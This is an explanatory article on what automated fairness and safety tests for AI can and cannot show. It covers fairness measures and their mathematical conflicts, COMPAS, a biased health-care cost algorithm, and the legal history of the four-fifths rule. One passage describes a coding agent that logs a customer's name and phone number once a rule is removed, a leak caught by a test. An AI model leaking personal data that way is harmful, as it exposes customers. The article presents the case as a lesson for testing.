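# The limits of automated testing for responsible AI: fairness thresholds, rare situations and overreliance on metrics

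## What an automated fairness or safety test does

Banks and employers use software that learns from data to score people and help decide who gets a loan or an interview. Other AI systems answer questions, write code or carry out whole tasks for a user. The work of keeping such systems fair, safe and accountable is usually called "responsible AI", and automated testing is one of its main tools. In an automated test, software feeds a system a set of inputs, turns the system's behaviour into a number and compares that number with a limit. The system passes if the number stays within the limit.

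These tests take few resources to run, are repeatable, and catch faults that someone has thought to look for. It is harder to tell what else a pass shows, and that depends on every step that produced the result.

### From inputs to a verdict

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the standard practice in fairness testing. A practitioner picks a fairness measure, which is a single number that compares how a system treats two or more groups, computes it on a test set, and compares the result with a fixed limit. This limit, called the fairness threshold, is the largest gap between groups that the test accepts. For a hiring system, the test set might be past applications, each with a record of the applicant's group and whether the applicant was qualified. The software runs the system on every application, counts the decisions for each group,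 and calculates the measure. Nobody needs to look inside the system to do this. *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* (Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues, 2026) notes that most research on fairness testing uses only inputs and outputs, because few people outside a company can see how its models work.

A safety test has the same structure but often needs a more complex scorer. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* covers tests of agents, which are systems that use tools over many steps. The input is a task, and the scorer is a "grader", which can be code, a language model (a "model judge") or a person. Code is fast and gives the same answer every time, but it can reject a correct answer that arrives in an unexpected form. A model judge can grade free text, but its grades vary somewhat between runs and need to be calibrated against those of human graders. People give the most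 trusted grades but are slow and expensive. What the grader checks also matters. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but it is better to check whether the reservation exists in the database.

The test result then goes to a release pipeline, the automated steps that carry a new version from developers to users. TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component*, documentation for Google's machine-learning software, describes a component that runs the new model and the one in service on the same data. The component marks the new model as "blessed", meaning fit for release, only if it meets criteria that the developer wrote. The sample code requires accuracy of at least 0.5 and no drop from the current model, both across a set of trips and for each hour of the day.

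A fairness gate checks a gap between groups instead of accuracy. In a hypothetical scenario from *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), the gap for one language group exceeds the threshold, so the pipeline blocks the release and opens a repair ticket with examples. A reviewer can approve the release only after it passes a new test. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a failed test also triggers retraining, and contrasts it with toolkits such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 that produce a report for someone to read. Some gates have a third outcome. The gate defined in *AgentAssay* (2026) sends the release to manual review if the results are inconclusive or the tests cover too little.

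### Why teams automate

One reason to automate these tests is speed. The fairness check in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* takes about 41 seconds per model, under 5 per cent of common training times, so a team can run it on every version and compare the results. Without tests, Anthropic observes, a team waits for complaints, fixes the fault by hand and hopes that nothing else has broken. When a stronger model comes out, that team needs weeks to check it, while a team with a test suite needs days.

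Automated testing works best at catching old faults that come back. A regression test checks something the system already does correctly, so its pass rate should be near 100 per cent and any fall is a warning. Course material from Anthropic describes a case at an insurer whose programming agent reads a file of standing instructions. One line forbids the agent to log full requests and responses, which can hold personal data. Somebody cuts that line to shorten the file, reasoning that another safeguard already keeps any field tagged "personal" out of the logs. The change triggers the test suite, and the agent, when asked to add some logging, now logs an entire response. The insurer's policy script passes this because no field in the response has the tag, even though one free-text field contains a customer's name and phone number. A separate check for logged responses fails and stops the change.

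The automated tests caught the agent leaking a phone number, but only because somebody had written the fifth check. The other four passed. This is why the same course material tells teams to turn every incident in live use into a permanent test.

### Counting decisions in two groups

Fairness measures are calculated from a few counts. A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which law or policy forbids discrimination. Suppose a hiring system assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two such groups, A and B, and the test set records which applicants were actually qualified.

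| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
| Selected | 500 | 200 |
| Selected and qualified (true positives) | 350 | 140 |
| Selected but not qualified (false positives) | 150 | 60 |
| Rejected though qualified (false negatives) | 150 | 60 |
| Rejected and not qualified (true negatives) | 350 | 740 |

Five rates follow, and they differ mainly in what goes on the bottom of the fraction.

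| Rate | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | share of the group that the system selects | 500/1,000 = 0.50 | 200/1,000 = 0.20 |
| Base rate | share of the group that is truly qualified | 500/1,000 = 0.50 | 200/1,000 = 0.20 |
| True positive rate | share of the qualified that the system selects | 350/500 = 0.70 | 140/200 = 0.70 |
| False positive rate | share of the unqualified that the system selects | 150/500 = 0.30 | 60/800 = 0.075 |
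| Positive predictive value | share of the selected who are qualified | 350/500 = 0.70 | 140/200 = 0.70 |

"Positive" here means a yes from the system, which benefits a job applicant. In criminal justice, a positive is often a "high risk" label, so a false positive is the error that harms the person.

Each of the four common group measures requires one or two of these rates to be equal across groups. Here $D=1$ means a person is selected, $Y=1$ means the person is qualified, and $G$ is the person's group.

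Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates: $P(D=1 \mid G=A) = P(D=1 \mid G=B)$. In the example, the rates are 0.50 for A and 0.20 for B, a gap of 0.30. Testers often express this comparison as an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. For B, the ratio is 0.20/0.50 = 0.40, half the warning threshold of 0.8 used in a US rule of thumb.

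*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced two alternatives that take the true outcome into account. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, $P(D=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(D=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$, so that a qualified person has the same chance of being selected in either group. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates. The example meets equal opportunity, with a true positive rate of 0.70 in both groups. It fails equalised odds because an unqualified applicant from A is four times as likely to be selected as one from B.

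Predictive parity requires that, among the people selected, the same share be qualified in each group: $P(Y=1 \mid D=1, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid D=1, G=B)$. In both groups, 70 per cent of the selected applicants are qualified, so the system meets this measure too.

If the team sets a fairness threshold of 0.10 for every measure, the results are these:

| Measure | Gap between A and B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
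| Demographic parity | 0.30 | Fail |
| Equal opportunity | 0 | Pass |
| Equalised odds (larger of the two gaps) | 0.225 | Fail |
| Predictive parity | 0 | Pass |

The system gets two passes and two fails on the same set of decisions, and the calculations are correct. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that when base rates differ between groups, no system that makes mistakes can have both predictive parity and equal error rates.

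Even a system that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else would fail the demographic parity test. It would select 500 people from A and 200 from B, so its impact ratio would still be 0.40. Hardt and colleagues made this objection to demographic parity in general terms, and they also objected that a system can pass while selecting unqualified people from one group. For example, a system could select 200 qualified people from A and 200 people at random from B, of whom about 40 would be qualified, and it would pass with a gap of zero.

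### The fairness threshold and the decision cut-off

Most systems of this kind give each person a score and then accept those who score above a decision cut-off. This cut-off is easy to confuse with the fairness threshold because people call both "the threshold". Moving the cut-off changes who gets the job, but the fairness threshold only determines whether the system passes the test. If the team in the example relaxed its fairness threshold from 0.10 to 0.35, the system would pass all four tests, and every applicant would get the same decision as before.

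The decision cut-off does affect the fairness result, though, because it determines every count in the table. Chouldechova examined COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, using records of 6,150 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida. The scores approximately satisfied predictive parity when the cut-off for "high risk" was 4 or higher, but not when it was lower. A claim that a score is fair by this measure therefore needs to state the cut-off. Equalised odds does not always depend on the cut-off, since Hardt and colleagues show that if the score itself satisfies it, so does any single cut-off applied to both groups.

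### What a pass asserts

In the example, passing the equal opportunity test means that the gap in true positive rates was no larger than 0.10 for this version of the system, at this decision cut-off, on these 2,000 applicants, with these records of group and qualification. This result is useful because every part of it can be checked. The test does not measure the false positive rate, how the system treats other applicants, or whether the people who recorded applicants as "qualified" were right.

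A pass also doesn't explain why the numbers came out as they did. Hardt and colleagues call measures like these "oblivious" because they depend only on the group, the true outcome and the system's decision or score. They prove that two situations with different causes, which people might well judge differently, can produce identical data on all three. No oblivious test can distinguish between such situations, however large the sample. Likewise, a fail shows that a gap exceeded a limit, but not whether the gap amounts to discrimination.

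An agent's test result can also vary from run to run. An agent that succeeds at a task 75 per cent of the time will pass three trials in a row only about 42 per cent of the time ($0.75^3$). The test's definition of success can be wrong too. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

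Passing a test shows only that a model met the test's criteria when it was tested. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) points out that AIF360 and Fairlearn, two open-source fairness toolkits, evaluate a model at a single point in time. By contrast, Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recomputes its bias measures on successive windows of live data and sends an alert when they leave an allowed range.

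### How practitioners say they test

Interview studies suggest that many working teams never compute the four measures. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 people who worked on four AI projects, including a sign-language translator and a facial recognition system, at one large South American software company. The interviewees checked whether their systems worked for people of different skin tones, ethnicities and physical abilities, whether they behaved consistently on unfamiliar inputs, and whether the training data represented groups evenly. They mostly improvised their methods, which included repeated trial and adjustment, altered or synthetic images, and comparisons between user groups. Data scientists and programmers did most of the testing, and professional testers played a minor role. The interviewees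 complained of limited data, deadlines, missing tools and gaps in their own training.

When these teams did use numbers, they named accuracy, precision and recall. Precision is another name for positive predictive value and recall for the true positive rate, so both become fairness measures when a team computes them separately for each group. Computing them only for all groups combined can hide differences between the groups.

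*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) found the same habit more widely. Of 26 practitioners, with backgrounds across 23 countries, 3 used explicit fairness measures, 11 used ordinary performance measures as a stand-in, and 12 did little or no fairness evaluation. One considered a model fair if its accuracy was above 80 per cent. The hiring system in the example has a pooled accuracy of 79 per cent, which does not show the fourfold difference in false positive rates. The two studies share an author and their samples are small, so the proportions are a rough guide at best.

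Fairness testing in US lending looks different, probably because of the law. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators. Every participant who worked at a lender covered by the fair lending statutes described a dedicated unit for this testing. Firms typically rate each model by risk and give the riskiest, such as those that approve or price loans, a full analysis that may include impact ratios. Many lenders are wary of collecting data on race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. The choice of measure and threshold still varied between firms, which participants attributed partly to a lack of specific guidance. What regulators accepted also limited what firms tested. One engineer said that firms tested for race and sex but had little interest in the other characteristics the law protects, because the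 regulators seemed satisfied.

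## Why fairness measures conflict, and why the choice depends on the decision

The hiring system in the example passed two fairness tests and failed two. Better engineering would not have fixed this unless it made the predictions perfect, because the rates are mathematically linked. The conflict Chouldechova proved follows from one equation, which can be derived from the definitions in a few lines.

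### The equation behind the conflict

Take a group of $n$ people with base rate $p$. It contains $pn$ qualified people and $(1-p)n$ unqualified people. If TPR is the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, the system selects $\text{TPR} \times pn$ qualified people and $\text{FPR} \times (1-p)n$ unqualified ones. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the qualified share of everyone selected. So for each qualified person selected there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ unqualified ones:

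$$\frac{\text{FPR} \times (1-p)}{\text{TPR} \times p} = \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}$$

Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

Nothing about how the system works appears here, so the equation holds just as well for a hiring panel as for software.

In the example, both groups have a TPR of 0.70 and a PPV of 0.70, so the last two factors multiply to 0.30 for each group. The first factor is 1 for group A, where half the applicants are qualified, and 0.25 for group B, where a fifth are. That gives false positive rates of 0.30 and 0.075, a fourfold gap that comes entirely from the base rates.

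The team can close the gap in false positive rates, but doing so opens a gap in another measure. If it keeps the PPV at 0.70 in both groups and lowers A's false positive rate to B's 0.075, A's true positive rate must fall to 0.175, and the system selects about 88 of A's 500 qualified applicants instead of 350. If the team instead keeps both true positive rates at 0.70 and raises B's false positive rate to 0.30 by selecting another 180 unqualified people from B, only 37 per cent of B's selected applicants are qualified. Perfect prediction removes the conflict because the PPV is 1, which makes the middle factor and the false positive rate zero, whatever the base rate.

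Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability, using three conditions. Calibration within groups means, for example, that 30 per cent of the people in each group who score 0.3 have the outcome. Balance for the positive class means that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class means the same for people who do not.

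The proof is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. If $x$ is the average score of people with the outcome and $y$ the average score of those without it, then $px + (1-p)y = p$, which rearranges to

$$y = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-x)$$

The two balance conditions require both groups to share the same $x$ and $y$. When the base rates differ, all three conditions can hold only if $x=1$ and $y=0$, which is perfect prediction. When the base rates are equal, all three can hold without perfect prediction, for instance if everyone gets the same score, though such a score is of little use. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) extends the conflict to measures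 of how much each group gains from a scarce resource.

### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict had become public a few months before that proof. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica said that COMPAS, the tool for scoring defendants, was biased against Black people. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters matched the scores of defendants in Broward County to their criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

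| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (1 − TPR) | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica pointed to the error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, pointed to the last row. Its *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of bias and argued that the scores were equally accurate for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended the tool in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, and Chouldechova reports that they checked its calibration and found it sound.

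Both sides' figures were correct, and the identity shows how they could be. If white defendants had the same PPV and true positive rate as Black defendants, their lower base rate alone would have put their false positive rate at 27 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for Black defendants. Chouldechova calculates that, with equal PPVs, the false negative rate for Black defendants would have to rise to about 70 per cent to bring their false positive rate down to that of white defendants. She also found that large gaps remained at a cut-off of 7, higher than the ProPublica cut-off that some critics thought too low.

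The two sides were answering different questions. A judge who has a defendant's score wants to know how likely that defendant is to reoffend, which the PPV describes. The false positive rate covers only people who will not reoffend, and nobody can identify them at the hearing. According to ProPublica, Northpointe dismissed the errors as of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". But the chance of being labelled high-risk anyway matters a great deal to a defendant who would not have reoffended.

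*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building ProPublica's data set had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting it changes the PPVs but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### How much conflict remains in practice

The proofs rule out exact equality, which few testers demand. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when a test accepts small gaps between groups. They divided each rate into steps of 0.01 and counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV that two groups could have under Chouldechova's identity. They found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance, all at equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of 0.10. Even with a tolerance of 0.05, they found many combinations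 when the base rates differed by less than 20 percentage points, and they report that differences of 10 to 15 points are common.

The hiring example supports them. Suppose the team raises the decision cut-off only for group A, and the system now selects 310 qualified and 80 unqualified applicants from that group.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
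| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.795 | 0.70 | 0.095 |

With a fairness threshold of 0.10, the system now passes equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity. It still fails demographic parity, with selection rates of 0.39 and 0.20. Forty qualified people from A have also lost their places.

Bell and colleagues also searched five real data sets for such solutions: lists of people to select that kept all three gaps within tolerance without lowering the PPV. In Taiwanese loan data, where the base rates were 21 per cent for women and 24 per cent for men, a suitable list existed at every length they tried. In Bangladeshi diabetes data, where the base rates were 90 per cent for women and 45 per cent for men, one existed only if the list held 5 to 10 per cent of the patients. For a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27 per cent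 for rural pupils and 9 per cent for urban ones, there was no suitable list. The base rates in the exam data differ by less than 20 points, so the rule of thumb is less reliable when base rates are far from 50 per cent.

These results are probably optimistic, because the search could use everyone's true outcome when it chose the list, and a working model cannot. The search shows that an acceptable selection exists, but not that a model could find it from the information in an application form.

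This doesn't contradict the approximate theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. They proved that the room for agreement between fairness measures shrinks to nothing as the tolerance approaches zero, and Bell and colleagues measured that room at tolerances people might use. Whether a gap of 0.05 or 0.10 is acceptable is a separate question.

### Whether fairness requires equal rates at all

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that most of these measures are not requirements of fairness, so failing to meet them all is not a dilemma. In his thought experiment, each person randomly receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the number on the label as its score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to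 predict better.

Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land in line with their labels, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30 per cent in room A and 40 per cent in room B, the false negative rates are 10 and 40 per cent, and the PPVs are 75 and 60 per cent. These rates differ because the coins in room A are easier to predict. The algorithm violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, all except calibration within groups.

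If the algorithm is fair, and it is hard to see whom it wrongs, then equal error rates are not necessary for fairness in general. But Hedden grants that unequal rates can be evidence of unfairness, that real groups differ from the rooms in the example because race and sex shape people's lives, and that a fair prediction can be used in an unfair decision. A reply to Hedden, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accepts that the criteria are not necessary for every system. It argues, however, that the coin case does not apply to most automated decision systems now in use, and that the criteria may be necessary for some of them.

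Unequal error rates between groups give a tester reason to investigate, since the difference may come from a biased input or from one group's outcomes being harder to predict.

Calibration is also an unsafe default, because the result depends on which groups the tester compares. COMPAS looked well calibrated by race but not by sex. Among people with a high-risk score in ProPublica's data, 47.5 per cent of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of men. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

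### Who bears the cost of each error

If a system cannot equalise every fairness measure, someone has to decide which gap matters most. One sensible way is to consider how each error harms the person it affects.

| Decision | What a positive leads to | Who is hurt by a false positive | Who is hurt by a false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | The court detains the defendant | A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble | Victims of a crime that detention would have prevented |
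| Cancer screening | The clinic calls the patient back | A healthy patient, who faces worry and more tests | A patient whose cancer goes untreated |
| Fraud investigation | The agency investigates the claimant | An honest claimant | The public budget |

In bail decisions, the strongest case is for comparing false positive rates, because they describe how often harmless defendants in each group risk jail. A false negative benefits the defendant, as *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* points out. Chouldechova quantifies the harm of unequal false positive rates in sentencing. If a high-risk label raises a sentence from the minimum to the maximum, the average sentences of non-reoffenders in the two groups differ by the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the maximum and the minimum. If the label adds 12 months, ProPublica's figures imply that, among defendants who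 would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants.

The public also has a stake. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. Those estimates support a lower decision cut-off overall, but they do not justify putting more of the false alarms on one group.

In cancer screening the order reverses. A missed cancer usually does far more harm than an unnecessary second scan, so the first comparison should be of false negative rates, which is the same as testing for equal opportunity. Bell and colleagues apply this reasoning to any decision about who gets help. In their example, a school uses predictions to offer tutoring, and the worry is that it will miss pupils who need it. The same reasoning can apply even to a reoffending score, because US federal probation officers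 use one to direct support towards people at high risk, who may benefit from a high score. A vendor that sells one score for both detention and support therefore cannot settle on a single fairness measure for it.

Fraud investigation resembles bail, but with a much lower base rate. A benefits system might catch 80 per cent of fraud and wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest claimants. In a group of 10,000 people with a fraud rate of 1 per cent, it would flag 80 fraudsters and 495 honest people, so 86 per cent of those flagged would be honest. In a group of the same size with a fraud rate of 2 per cent, 75 per cent of those flagged would be honest. The system satisfies equalised odds because its error rates are the same for both groups, but a flag is weaker evidence of fraud in the group with less fraud. If investigators treat every flag as near-proof, this gap in PPV should also be tested.

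An investigation also burdens the claimant before it reaches a verdict. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that a system can save an agency money by shifting delay, paperwork and appeals onto claimants, and that an audit should count these burdens as part of the system's performance.

### When the recorded outcome is the wrong target

All the measures so far except demographic parity compare a decision with a recorded outcome, so they depend on the accuracy of that record. The COMPAS data record arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova notes that US police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in the FBI figures she used, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the base rates and error rates will be wrong, and the tester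 cannot work out by how much from the same data.

Researchers could measure the damage in the case of one health-care algorithm. US hospitals and insurers use such tools to find patients with complex needs for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

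The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to generate $5,147 in costs and white patients $4,995. But the programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs, so the researchers also compared the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, 26.3 per cent more than the 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers such as transport, competing demands from work, and distrust or bias in dealings with doctors. Because the algorithm predicted cost, it treated these differences in spending as differences in need.

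To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A separate experiment tested replacing cost with a closer measure of need and found a smaller effect, although Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute the larger rise to that change. In that experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data. The highest-risk group was 14.1 per cent Black when the models predicted total cost and 26.7 per cent when they predicted active chronic conditions.

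An equal-error test on cost would not have exposed the problem. Two patients might have the same five chronic conditions, but one sees specialists all year and costs $30,000, while the other cannot get time off work for appointments and costs $8,000. The algorithm gives the second patient a low score. The year's bills are low, so the test counts the score as a true negative, even though this patient most needed help. The test might still have found a gap between the groups, but only in how accurately the algorithm predicted bills.

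A test of demographic parity, which compares selection rates, would have wrongly suggested that white patients were disadvantaged. Black patients made up 11.9 per cent of the sample and 17.7 per cent of those identified automatically, so their selection rate was about 1.6 times that of white patients.

The researchers found the fault because they had a second record, of patients' health, to compare with the first. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a mix of predicted health and predicted cost, while keeping the same inputs and training process, cut that excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

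## Where fairness thresholds come from and why they do not transfer

A team with a fairness measure and a record of outcomes it trusts still has to decide how large a gap between groups should fail the test. Many teams borrow an existing threshold. A common choice is 0.8, which comes from US employment law, where officials used it to decide which employers to examine more closely.

### A rule of thumb from 1978

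The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but let employers keep using ability tests. Those tests often screened out minority applicants without evidence that scores predicted job performance. In 1971 the Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* that a practice with this effect, known as adverse impact, is illegal even if the employer did not intend to discriminate, unless business necessity justifies it. Federal agencies then disagreed about the details, and by the end of 1976 they had two sets of guidelines.

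In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Justice and Labor agreed on a single set of guidelines, the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, but not if it is above (EEOC, 2024).

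In the notice that introduced the ratio, the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), the agencies called it a "rule of thumb" for focusing enforcement on "serious discrepancies" and warned that it "cannot be applied automatically". They did not intend it to settle whether an employer had discriminated. An employer whose ratio fell below 0.8 could replace the selection procedure or defend it by showing that it predicted job performance.

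The notice also gives two cases in which the ratio misleads. An employer that recruits widely may fall below 0.8 because its outreach attracts an unusually large pool of applicants. An employer with a bad reputation may discourage minority applicants from applying and so escape scrutiny. Under the regulation, a gap of less than a fifth can still be adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, while a larger gap may not be if the numbers are small.

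Courts have been just as cautious. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, review the case law and conclude that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, the courts' term for adverse impact. Judges more often ask whether the gap could have arisen by chance, and some also ask whether it is large enough to matter in practice. Even a convincing gap does not decide the case, but it does require the employer to justify the practice.

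### The rule's legal standing in 2026

The US government is now abandoning the Guidelines. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion requested by the EEOC's chair. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. The opinion concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal effects regardless of likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions based on race.

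The opinion illustrates this pressure with *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. Using the results risked a disparate-impact claim, so the department threw them out, which denied promotions to people who had earned them. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself illegal discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than another, so the same pressure exists almost everywhere.

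To remove it, the office reads Title VII as covering only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. On this reading, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The person suing must prove that this particular practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one. The office also objects to the paperwork, because an employer defending a test under the Guidelines must meet between 19 and 34 "essential" documentation requirements, depending on the type of study it runs.

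The opinion does not discuss the 0.8 ratio. The ratio arguably eases part of the problem the office describes, because it was meant to let agencies ignore small gaps.

*Griggs* is a serious problem for the government's reading because the Supreme Court ruled for the workers even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute and required employers to show that a challenged practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The office acknowledges the findings in *Griggs* but replies that the facts showed a serious risk of intentional discrimination. It also relies on a 2026 Supreme Court decision about a different statute, the Voting Rights Act. When officials proposed revising the Guidelines in the 1980s, defenders were already arguing that the Guidelines follow principles Congress enacted and the Supreme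 Court confirmed.

The dispute also affects the data needed for testing. The EEOC has voted 2–1 to propose ending employers' annual reports on the demographic make-up of their workforce. The law firm Seyfarth reports that Commissioner Kotagal defended collecting such data for disparate-impact purposes, and that Chair Lucas cited the Justice Department's opinion in reply. Employers could still keep their own records, but nobody can calculate an impact ratio without data on group membership.

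Because of the opinion, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal hiring, has already removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations. According to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*, the interim rule took effect on 31 July and is likely to have little practical effect on private employers. OPM invited comments for 60 days and kept its requirements that hiring procedures be job-related, professionally developed, based on sound job analysis and free of prohibited discrimination.

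The EEOC's regulatory agenda goes further and includes a final rule to rescind the Guidelines, according to Constangy's *The Big Ten*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review points out that an agenda states what an agency intends and does not change existing law.

Employers therefore remain bound by Title VII, including its 1991 disparate-impact provisions, and by the Supreme Court's decisions. The Justice Department's opinion guides federal agencies, but courts do not have to follow it, and workers can still sue. Some places add their own requirements, such as New York City's yearly bias audit for automated hiring tools. Rescinding the Guidelines would remove the four-fifths rule from federal regulations but leave the courts' own statistical tests in place, because those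 tests never depended on the rule.

### How 0.8 moved into software

Developers use the ratio for a different purpose than the agencies did. The agencies calculated it after an employer had made its decisions, to see whether to ask further questions. Raghavan and Kim describe how computer scientists made it a goal of model training, in which software searches for the most accurate model with an impact ratio of at least 0.8. Vendors also cite the ratio as a sign of legal compliance, and researchers apply it well beyond employment.

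Some fairness toolkits include a default threshold, and others don't. In AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, the functions that compute the impact ratio return only the number, and the tester decides whether it is acceptable. DALEX, another open-source toolkit, has a fairness check that accepts ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 by default. It applies this range to accuracy, error rates and predictive value as well as to selection rates, although the 1978 rule covers only selection rates.

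A default like this can determine whether a system passes. After the team in the hiring example raised the decision cut-off for group A, the system passed equalised odds with false positive rates of 0.16 and 0.075. The ratio of the two rates is 0.47, so the system would fail a test that required a ratio of at least 0.8.

### Ratio or difference

The same thing happens with selection rates. The table applies two common thresholds, an impact ratio of at least 0.8 and a difference of no more than 10 percentage points, to four pairs of rates. The second and fourth pairs come from Raghavan and Kim.

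| Higher selection rate | Lower selection rate | Impact ratio | Ratio test | Difference | Difference test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 80% | 0.82 | Pass | 18 points | Fail |
| 90% | 73% | 0.81 | Pass | 17 points | Fail |
| 5% | 3.5% | 0.70 | Fail | 1.5 points | Pass |
| 2% | 1.5% | 0.75 | Fail | 0.5 points | Pass |

The two tests disagree on every row. If $a$ is the higher rate and $b$ the lower one, the ratio test requires $b \geq 0.8a$, so the difference $a-b$ can be at most $0.2a$. That allows a difference of 19.6 percentage points when $a$ is 98 per cent, but only 1 point when $a$ is 5 per cent. The difference test always allows 10 points, which equals the ratio test's limit only when $a$ is 50 per cent. The ratio test is more lenient than the difference test above that rate and stricter below it.

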